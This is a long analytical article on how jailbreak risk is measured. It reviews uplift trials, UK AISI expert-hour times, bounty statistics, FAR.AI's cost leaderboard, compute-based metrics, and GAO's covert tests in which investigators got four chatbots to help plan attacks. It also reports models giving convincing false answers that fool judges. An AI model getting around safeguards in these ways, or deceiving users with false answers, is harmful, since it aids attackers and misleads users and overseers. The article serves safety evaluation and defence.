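These answers fooled every judge in the study that relied on reading the output. A benchmark would therefore count them as successful bypasses and make the model appear less safe than it was. Probes detected the false answers reliably, and Panfilov and colleagues checked the probes on questions whose answers could be verified. An outside tester usually can't use probes on a closed product, because they require access to the model's internals.

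*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) suggests comparing each answer with a reference prepared in advance, so that the judge assesses the answer's accuracy instead of how harmful it sounds. However, someone has to write these references, and models capable of writing them tend to refuse.

False answers may frustrate an attacker who can't tell that they are false, but they are a poor safeguard. Panfilov and colleagues found no apparent cause for the behaviour, which varied unpredictably even between models of the same family. A nurse whose harmless question resembles a forbidden one would also be worse off with a convincing false answer than with a refusal. The study gives some support to MIRI's argument that developers don't fully control what training produces, although here the unplanned behaviour sometimes prevents harm.

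### Trials with people

Even a correct answer may not help a user who could have found it elsewhere or can't act on it. Researchers test for this with a trial of capability gain. They randomly assign people to work with or without the assistant, give everyone the same safe task that resembles part of a dangerous one, and compare how many in each group succeed.

The largest such trial in a laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn the main steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the trial but had no authority over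 its design.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the gap (P = 0.059). This group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

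This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months, but weak evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also tried. However, only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, while the other 47 did programming tasks.

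The two results are compatible. In Zhang and colleagues' study, chatbots alone often outscored the novices they were helping, so a participant could do well by passing on what the chatbot said. In the laboratory study, participants still had to keep cells alive and free of contamination. The chatbots also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

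Neither trial measures what a bypass adds. That would take three groups: one with only the internet, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one with a chatbot whose safeguards had been bypassed. The difference between the last two would show how much the safeguards prevent. Hong and colleagues switched the classifiers off for everyone who had a chatbot, so their chatbot users approximate the third group, without the loss of accuracy that a jailbreak might cause. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for both research and harm. The safeguards may have failed, or they may have correctly allowed information with ordinary scientific uses. Either way, most of these participants seem not to have needed a jailbreak.

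Safe tasks also leave out parts of a real attack. In the laboratory trial, participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so finishing the tasks would not show that someone could make a weapon. But a real attacker might work for longer than 39 four-hour sessions, ask other people for help, or use chatbots more skilfully. For example, two in five of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, although a photograph of a failing cell culture seems an obvious thing to ask about.

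The models in such trials also go out of date quickly. The laboratory participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and much stronger models had appeared by the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

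## Measuring the time and money needed to find a jailbreak

Skilled testers can eventually jailbreak almost any chatbot, so for a well-defended product it is often more useful to know how much work a jailbreak takes. An attack success rate measures this poorly. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

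A rate near zero is just as hard to interpret, because the tester may have stopped too soon. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to 12 recent defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although the defences had almost never failed in the original reports.

One remedy is to set the same resource limit for every attack. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares attacks under the same limit on calls to the target model, because attackers' resources can differ even when the requests and the judge are the same. Other testers measure the effort itself, in hours, dollars or computation. "Work factor" is the computer security term for the effort an attacker needs to break a system.

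### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, records how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they have found one for every system they tested. The institute's standard is demanding, because the jailbreak has to extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. The report came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and covers models released up to October of that year.

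Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work, gave further times.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

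The last row fits how companies build safeguards, since the strongest classifiers cover only a few subjects. Davies thinks this also explains why people disagree about how easy jailbreaking is. A company can truthfully report that its new model is robust on biology while users post offensive output from it the same day.

The first row is the most widely quoted, as a 40-fold improvement in six months. However, the specialists broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, and had to invent a new one for the later system. The ten minutes therefore measure how long it takes to find and apply somebody else's attack. If the later jailbreak became public, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the company fixed the weakness.

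The time taken to find one jailbreak is also a noisy measurement. If a search had the same chance of succeeding in every hour of work, one success after seven hours would be compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours (a 95% interval). The times for two equally strong systems would differ 40-fold or more in about 5% of comparisons, and tenfold or more in about 18%. Real searches are less random than this because experts learn as they go. The 40-fold difference is probably real, but much of the difference between companies could be luck if each company's figure comes from one search.

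The Institute also asked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with the average success of attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the larger improvements to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training. Greater capability can even help an attacker who communicates with the model in a language or code that a weaker classifier doesn't understand.

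Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It is counted from when the specialists start work on a particular model, so it leaves out the years they spent acquiring their skills and tools. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

### Bounties and how to read a zero

A company can also offer money for jailbreaks and add up the hours people spend looking for them. In an early test of its classifiers, Anthropic gave outsiders ten forbidden questions and let them use any technique against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, an attack counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. The Decoder reported that 183 people spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months competing for $15,000, and that none found a universal jailbreak.

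Requiring all ten answers is strict because an attack that works on 75% of questions, each independently of the others, would get all ten right on a single pass only about 6% of the time. That attack would still be very useful to someone who wanted help with a weapon. A bounty with this rule can therefore go unclaimed even when participants have found serious jailbreaks. This is one reason to grade jailbreaks by severity, as a draft scale from Anthropic does.

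The classifiers also went through more than 3,700 hours of human testing, which produced one fully successful attack, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. Anthropic later announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that it had raised the reward to as much as $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version that protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SecurityWeek reported that an external bounty programme for Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours.

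Zero jailbreaks in 1,000 hours does not mean that the rate is zero. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−rT)

If testers find no jailbreaks in T hours, the 95% upper bound is the rate r at which that would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives r = 3.0/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 hours, the bound is about 3 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. At that rate, another 1,000 hours of the same work would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. If testers find one jailbreak, the same reasoning gives a bound of 4.74/T.

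| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper bound per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty on the classifiers | about 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Further human testing of the classifiers | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Bounty on Fable 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |

The Fable 5 result gives the weakest bound of the three because the test was shorter, even though the result sounds better than one success in 3,700 hours. Fable 5 wasn't necessarily easier to break, but the bounty is weaker evidence against that possibility.

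These bounds apply to future attackers only if those attackers resemble the testers, and they might not. Participants in the first bounty spent about 16 hours each on average. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, 183 people working 16 hours each might never find it, even though their combined time is far more than 100 hours. A criminal group could work on the problem for months. It could also use methods the participants lacked. The UK AI Security Institute later built an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers.

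Most users, however, are much less skilled than the people who enter bounties. A teenager with an hour to spare is unlikely to come close to their results, so bounties may make a product look more vulnerable to casual misuse than it is.

Bounty results also have to be checked against jailbreaks claimed after launch. Anthropic examined the examples behind the jailbreak claim that followed Fable 5's launch. It concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, Eduard Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. Anthropic was judging its own product, but this is the right kind of objection, because publicly available information doesn't show that the important safeguards failed.

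Another company, 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks and has a commercial interest in them, did find working bypasses when it tried its catalogue on three Claude models. According to its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 130 of its jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Testing of Fable 5 ended early, so 11 is a minimum. These results don't contradict the bounty's, since a bypass can work without being universal. The fall from 130 to 11 probably exaggerates the improvement, because the Fable 5 test was short and because makers of newer models have had time to train them against known attacks.

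### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimated the cost of jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, most adapted from public sources, and recombined them automatically. The components allow more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

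The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests each: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosive; and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and they ran it on the full set only if it also passed that second round. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

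| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimated) |

On the weaker models, attacks were universal far more often when an expert chose their components than when the components were chosen at random. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. Expert and random attacks did best on the same combinations of model and domain, so they mostly exploited the same weaknesses.

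The $58 is the total cost of random testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Real attackers need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost someone who tries attacks one at a time and stops at the first that works:

cost ≈ price per attempt × number of attacks tried × attempts per attack

This attacker tests each attack on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and confirms the rest on about 100. The estimate also accounts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick expose fewer weaknesses than ten different tricks. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. If the attacker skips the first test, the cost rises to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

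The ranking of the models stays the same under all these changes, but the dollar amounts depend on how the attacker works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24. The estimate for the same domain is $206 for the careful attacker who stops at one confirmed jailbreak.

The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical report supports a weaker claim, because an attack had to be universal in only one domain to count towards the $58, and most of the random attacks that qualified were universal in just one. No random or expert attack was a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

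### What the $14,000 figure means

None of the random attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible rate of universal jailbreaks, then calculated the average cost of finding one at that rate. With no successes in 1,000 attacks, the highest plausible rate is about 3 per 1,000, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 attacks on average.

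The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, at 95% confidence, on the average amount an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak. The paper describes it as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. But if jailbreaks were as common as the bound allows, an attacker would have about a one in four chance of finding one after spending 30% of that sum.

The estimate also doesn't show which of the two models is stronger. All 12 combinations of model and domain where the researchers found no universal jailbreak have the same bound of $14,200, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The bound mostly reflects how much testing the researchers did. If they had tested twice as many attacks and still found nothing, it would have roughly doubled without any change to the models.

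Another method might find a jailbreak for less than $14,200. The test used only fixed attacks, because searches that adapt to each target would have been too expensive to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, which are the ones for which the leaderboard reports a zero.

### The judge and the missing biology jailbreaks

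Three automated evaluators had to agree before an answer counted as a success. One rated how fully the answer complied, another how relevant it was, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. When tested on 600 answers labelled by FAR.AI's red team, this system counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

Because the judge missed almost a quarter of successes, the threshold is much stricter than it looks. If the judge missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes in the sample, an attack that always worked would be expected to score only 67%, so it usually wouldn't count as universal.

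This could be part of the reason the researchers found no universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.5, but not all of it, because ten expert attacks passed the biology threshold on the older Grok 4.3. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes on the clearest answers. It missed 27% of successes for explosives, and if those misses had been spread evenly, the threshold would have been nearly impossible to reach, yet many attacks reached it.

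The judge's mistakes are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. The red team also read 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after reviewing disagreements.

The evaluators did not check whether the answers were accurate. Jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate, and Zhu and colleagues found some of this "jailbreak tax" even in the strongest model they tested. Timm and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the omission matters little because the tax "disappears" as models improve. Still, lost accuracy seems unlikely to explain the difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

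### The Minimal Standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, developers should deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of attacks from FAR.AI's set reliably gets usable help with the weapons or cyberattacks the standard covers. Timm and colleagues say this is achievable because other companies already run such defences and have described them publicly. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, and filtering inputs and outputs separately.

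Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. A failure means a cheap automated search can find attacks that competitors' products resist, while a pass does not show that a model is secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI products. That seems reasonable as a minimum, but the standard counts only failures to refuse. A company could pass by blocking nearly every question about chemistry, so a buyer would also need to test whether the model refuses harmless questions.

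A public standard may also lose value as companies prepare for it. Timm and colleagues withheld the details of successful attacks from the public version and plan to revise the set. They responsibly gave the companies an unredacted version to help them fix the weaknesses, but the same attacks will therefore be a poorer test next time.

### Computation

The dollar cost of finding a jailbreak depends on what companies charge, and the hours depend on who does the work. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters (the numbers that make it up) takes about 2NL operations to process L tokens, or pieces of text. An attack's total depends on how many times it runs the target model and any helper models, and on how much text each one processes.

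For each limit on the number of attempts, the researchers calculate two quantities:

risk = the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then

computation = the average number of operations spent per request by then

Plotting risk against computation gives a risk-compute curve. If the curve rises steeply near the start, the model takes little computation to break. The researchers summarise the curve in two ways. "Compute to 50% risk" is the computation at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests, and counts as infinite if that never happens. "Average efficiency" is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation spent, or the curve's average height. It can therefore distinguish between two attacks that both fall short of 50%.

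They tested small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to ten attempts at each. The table shows results for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. One attack used ready-made templates, and the other used the model's internal calculations to search for effective wording.

| Model size (parameters) | Templates: trillion operations to 50% risk | Templates: success after ten attempts | Search: trillion operations to 50% risk | Search: success after ten attempts |
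|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 98% | 173.7 | 81% |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |

The search took 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, while the templates took less than three times as much. Part of any such increase comes from the method of counting, since a bigger model needs more operations to produce the same answer. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so on this measure the templates needed fewer runs of it, or shorter answers from it, to reach 50%. The increase in computation for the templates is therefore not evidence that the larger model was better at refusing.

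Results for Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, are easier to interpret because the four versions tested, from successive stages of its training, were all the same size. The version trained only on example conversations resisted best, and the templates needed 52.4 trillion operations to reach 50% risk. This fell to 40.9 trillion after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 25.7 trillion after a final stage that rewarded correct answers. The success rate against that final version was 90% after ten attempts. A company that tests an intermediate version could therefore overestimate the robustness of the one it releases.

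Safety training also had mixed effects. Breaking a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training took slightly more computation with templates than breaking the ordinary version, at 24.5 trillion operations instead of 21.2 trillion. But the internal search, which never reached 50% on the ordinary version, reached it on the version with extra training after 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training covered prompts in natural language but not the strange text that such a search produces. The computation needed to break the version with extra training using templates also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least.

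The published totals appear to leave out the judge's computation, although the method is supposed to include it. By the paper's own formula, one judgement by the 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 29 trillion operations, which is more than several of the totals for complete attacks. Leaving it out may be fair, since a human attacker can read the answer without a judge, but including it would make the totals for attacks that need less computation look more alike.

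None of these amounts is large enough to deter an attacker. The longest test runs took about ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. The method is useful for comparing attacks and versions of a model, and the differences might matter more on a larger scale. But a person attacking a commercial chatbot doesn't supply the computing power that runs it, and is more likely to run out of patience, money or accounts.

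### Newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced the strongest models on FAR.AI's July leaderboard. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. A new model may not resist jailbreaks as well as the one it replaces. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, compared with ten for Grok 4.3, but it had about as many or more in every other domain. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in Franco's automated tests, though it faced a better attacker.

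OpenAI's published refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra can't be converted into the hours or dollars needed to find a jailbreak. It also leaves out the classifiers, and getting past them may be most of an attacker's work.

Anthropic sells its newest model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is public and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for the previous version. A measurement of how hard Fable is to jailbreak therefore doesn't cover someone who steals or misuses a Mythos account.

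Price cuts also complicate comparisons over time. FAR.AI's method multiplies the number of attempts by the price of each, so a model can become cheaper to jailbreak without any change in its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which is lower than the previous version's.

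### What each unit assumes about the attacker

| Unit | Assumed attacker | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | A specialist with experience and tools | Training and earlier tool-building |
| Bounty hours | Many people who want a prize and follow its rules | Long projects by one determined team |
| Dollars on FAR.AI's leaderboard | Someone who has FAR.AI's toolkit | Building the toolkit, labour and closed accounts |
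| Computation | Someone running a known automated attack | Labour, access and the company's response |

Expert hours and dollars spent on random testing can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. The Institute's specialists could change their approach whenever they learned something, while FAR.AI estimated the cost of a random search through fixed attacks. The Institute's harder system therefore isn't necessarily easier to break than Fable 5, even though seven hours of a specialist's time might cost $700 at $100 an hour and FAR.AI's estimate for Fable 5 was over $14,200. The same model could plausibly require both seven expert hours and $14,200 of random testing.

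All four units measure what it takes to find a jailbreak, but they are a poor guide to what it takes to use one that somebody else has found. That depends on whether the finder publishes it and how quickly the company responds. If a team publishes a jailbreak that took months to find, others may be able to use it for free for a few days. A fast response can also affect the finder, since a jailbreak that cost $58 to find may stop working before they finish a long project.

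Having to spend $14,200 would put off most teenagers and many lone attackers, but it is a small expense for a government or an organised criminal group. A measure of effort is therefore most useful when we can say which attackers that effort is supposed to deter.

### Whether the weakest model sets the risk

FAR.AI subtitled its announcement "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", arguing that an attacker refused by one chatbot will try others. If Grok 4.5 costs $58 to break, an attacker can use it instead of Fable 5, which costs over $14,200. On this view, a company's extra spending on safeguards achieves little until its competitors do the same.

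This is right if the models are equally useful to the attacker and switching is easy. But if only the stronger model can find the software flaw the attacker needs, Grok is not a substitute, however cheap it is to jailbreak, and the stronger model's safeguards determine the risk. Switching also means sending forbidden requests to several companies, any of which might notice the attacker.

Taken literally, the subtitle implies that the available model with the weakest safeguards always sets the risk. That model is an open one stripped of its refusals, so better safeguards on Grok and Gemini would be pointless too. FAR.AI avoids this conclusion by limiting its claim to reachable frontier models, which implicitly accepts that capability matters.

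The UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can therefore delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare. But one poorly protected frontier model can end that delay early.

For biology, FAR.AI's random attacks found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so even the weakest may have been fairly strong against such attacks, if the judge didn't miss too many successful ones. For cyber threats, explosives and chemical weapons, the differences between companies were real and large, and an attacker for whom Grok or Gemini was capable enough could jailbreak it cheaply.

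The argument about switching also applies only to people who try more than one chatbot. Someone in despair who asks for instructions for self-harm will probably ask the chatbot they already use, and its refusal may matter even if a competing chatbot would have answered. Neither FAR.AI's prices nor the Institute's times for biological misuse measure how well a chatbot protects that user.

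## Outside investigators' tests of live chatbots

Most benchmarks test a model directly, often without the classifiers, usage limits and account monitoring of the finished product. An investigator who signs up as an ordinary customer faces all of these, as an attacker would. GAO's covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 is the most prominent investigation of this kind.

### How GAO ran its test

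Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security and harm the economy. GAO did not tell the companies about the testing beforehand, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO released its 61-page report on 18 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO chose two scenarios after talking to experts. One was an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO took the four most-used platforms in April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It ran one test per platform and did not disclose which chatbot produced which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable'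 attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a blog post about the report, describes the method in more detail. The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with ready-made prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. When those prompts failed on all four platforms, the investigators improvised, adjusting each message to the chatbot's last answer. They planned to stop a test once the platform had given potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four platforms gave such information in under 12 working hours.

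All four chatbots refused or otherwise resisted at some point, but GAO says it got around their safeguards with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". It did not publish the prompts.

GAO then checked the information with the commander of a big-city bomb squad and a specialist from an association of electric companies. Investigators also visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said in an interview quoted by FedScoop that the experts had concluded that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

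These checks go well beyond those of most benchmarks, where the judge only reads the answer. They still aren't proof, because GAO built nothing and, by its own account, couldn't verify every step safely or in the time it had. According to Brinsa, GAO called information "viable" if someone could probably act on a plan based on it, whether or not the attack was likely to succeed.

The site visits also turned up mistakes, including a map with roads in the wrong places and an obstacle that one plan had missed, according to the Associated Press story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). An attacker who visited the place would probably notice errors like these. A novice would find it much harder to spot a technical error in the instructions, so the experts' opinion of the instructions matters more.

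### What four successes out of four can show

The result is strong evidence that a skilled team could get past the safeguards of all four leading products in spring 2026, but much weaker evidence of how often such a team would succeed. If every test had the same chance p of success, the chance of four successes in a row would be p⁴, which is 5% when p is about 0.47. The result therefore rules out success rates below about 47% with 95% confidence. For any one platform, a single success rules out only rates below 5% at the same confidence level.

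These would be rates for professionals with up to 24 working hours per platform. GAO's investigators posed as customers who knew little about AI, but they could change their approach whenever the chatbot refused. Hassan ignores this difference in a statement on the report, claiming that a terrorist can log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". GAO, however, notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

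The failure of the ready-made prompts suggests that the safeguards would have stopped some people who only copy published prompts, roughly the group that Narayanan and colleagues thought refusals could deter. The failure also illustrates why fixed benchmarks can mislead, since all four products would have appeared secure in a test that stopped after those prompts.

GAO's 12 hours can't be compared with the seven hours or more that the UK AI Security Institute's specialists spent on one system. The specialists were looking for a universal jailbreak in biology, usually the best-protected subject, whereas GAO needed only enough help for one plan on another subject. GAO's result also doesn't contradict the bounty on Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic launched that model after GAO's tests.

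The four results can't be used to rank the companies either, even if GAO revealed their names. Investigators might have bypassed one platform's safeguards sooner because its scenario was easier, and two platforms that shared a scenario might have differed by luck. Random assignment did prevent the investigators from pairing a platform they expected to be weak with a scenario they expected to be easy. A fair comparison would take many more tests.

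### Whether the chatbots made planning faster

GAO says the information was not new. In its view, the danger is that the chatbots could assemble it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

GAO measured the hours but not the weeks or months, because it had no comparison group doing the same task with a search engine and no chatbot. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did have such a group. GAO's comparison group might have needed weeks, or it might have produced a cruder plan in two days. GAO could have found out by asking the same experts to assess that group's plans.

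The chatbots probably saved some time, since they are good at collecting and combining scattered information. Faster planning would also leave a would-be attacker less time for second thoughts and others less time to notice. But the attacker would still have to obtain materials, travel and avoid the police, and GAO's test ended before any of that. If those steps take most of the time, getting a plan in hours might bring the attack forward only slightly.

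The gain might also be greater for some people than for others. An experienced engineer could probably have put together much of the information without help, while a beginner might have given up. A comparison would need to include people who resemble the attackers GAO worries about, not only its own investigators.

### The companies' replies

The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models or safeguards since the tests. According to Mascaro, Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working on safety with each release. These points are reasonable, since GAO published its findings about half a year after testing and all four companies had changed their products by then. But only another test could establish that the same investigators would fail today.

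Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. But it said it could not verify GAO's findings, and it objected to the comparison between models.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO counted the same test as a complete success for the attacker.

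Both counts can be right. The three bad answers may have supplied the essential help while the other 322 added little, in which case the safeguards failed rarely but when it mattered most. Alternatively, much of the plan may have come from answers that OpenAI's policy allows, each harmless enough on its own. More reliable refusals would address the first problem, but a company could enforce its existing policy perfectly and still have the second, which requires safeguards that assess the conversation as a whole.

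Walsh described a similar exchange with an unnamed company about more than 300 prompts. Its representatives said that a third had drawn benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Those categories account for all the prompts, so the company must have either omitted harmful answers through rounding or counted them as benign. Walsh replied that GAO had still obtained what it was after. He also said the test showed that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". This is close to MIRI's argument, although GAO observed people deliberately steering the chatbots.

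### Two other tests of attack planning

Before GAO's tests, between August and December 2025, analysts at the Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit that helps state and local governments with security, tried one jailbreak strategy on three popular platforms. They asked about explosives, attacks on infrastructure, the targeting of police officers and weaknesses at the US border. All three platforms gave detailed information on every topic, according to the center's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026).

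One strategy worked on different companies' chatbots and across different topics. This is more worrying than if each had required a separate trick, because an attacker who learns the strategy can use it on another chatbot. Like GAO, however, the analysts thought ordinary research would probably have turned up the same information.

They also thought, with "moderate confidence", that chatbots were unlikely to become much safer while keeping their full usefulness for legitimate purposes. A test of three products over five months can show how weak the safeguards were at the time, but not how much they might improve. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI have reported much larger differences between products than one would expect if improvement were impossible.

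The prediction is easier to defend if "full" usefulness means never blocking a harmless request. Fable 5 resisted FAR.AI's attacks with classifiers that also block many harmless requests, which made it somewhat less useful. But almost any safeguard will occasionally block a harmless request, and a company may consider that acceptable. The analysts advise police and infrastructure operators to revise their threat assessments and investigative methods, which would be sensible even if the prediction proved wrong and chatbots improved.

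Unlike these two investigations, a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gives a success rate. In November and December 2025, their testers posed as users planning violence in 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

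The results varied widely between chatbots. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases. If the overall average weights all ten chatbots equally, the other nine did so about 5% of the time on average. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%.

The 75% figure depends heavily on what counts as assistance. In one example, ChatGPT offered campus maps to someone who had asked about school violence. A campus map is easy to find and safe to give to almost anyone, but a person who had just heard those questions would be wrong to provide one. The figure is therefore better evidence that the chatbots overlooked warning signs than that they made an attack easier.

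### Mindgard and ChatGPT's images

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had found a different sort of bypass, in which small changes to a widely known prompt template made ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent images. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the BBC's story, says the finding concerned GPT-5.4, then the second-newest public version. Some of the images showed severe injuries or hinted at sexual crimes, although the prompt had not explicitly asked for such content.

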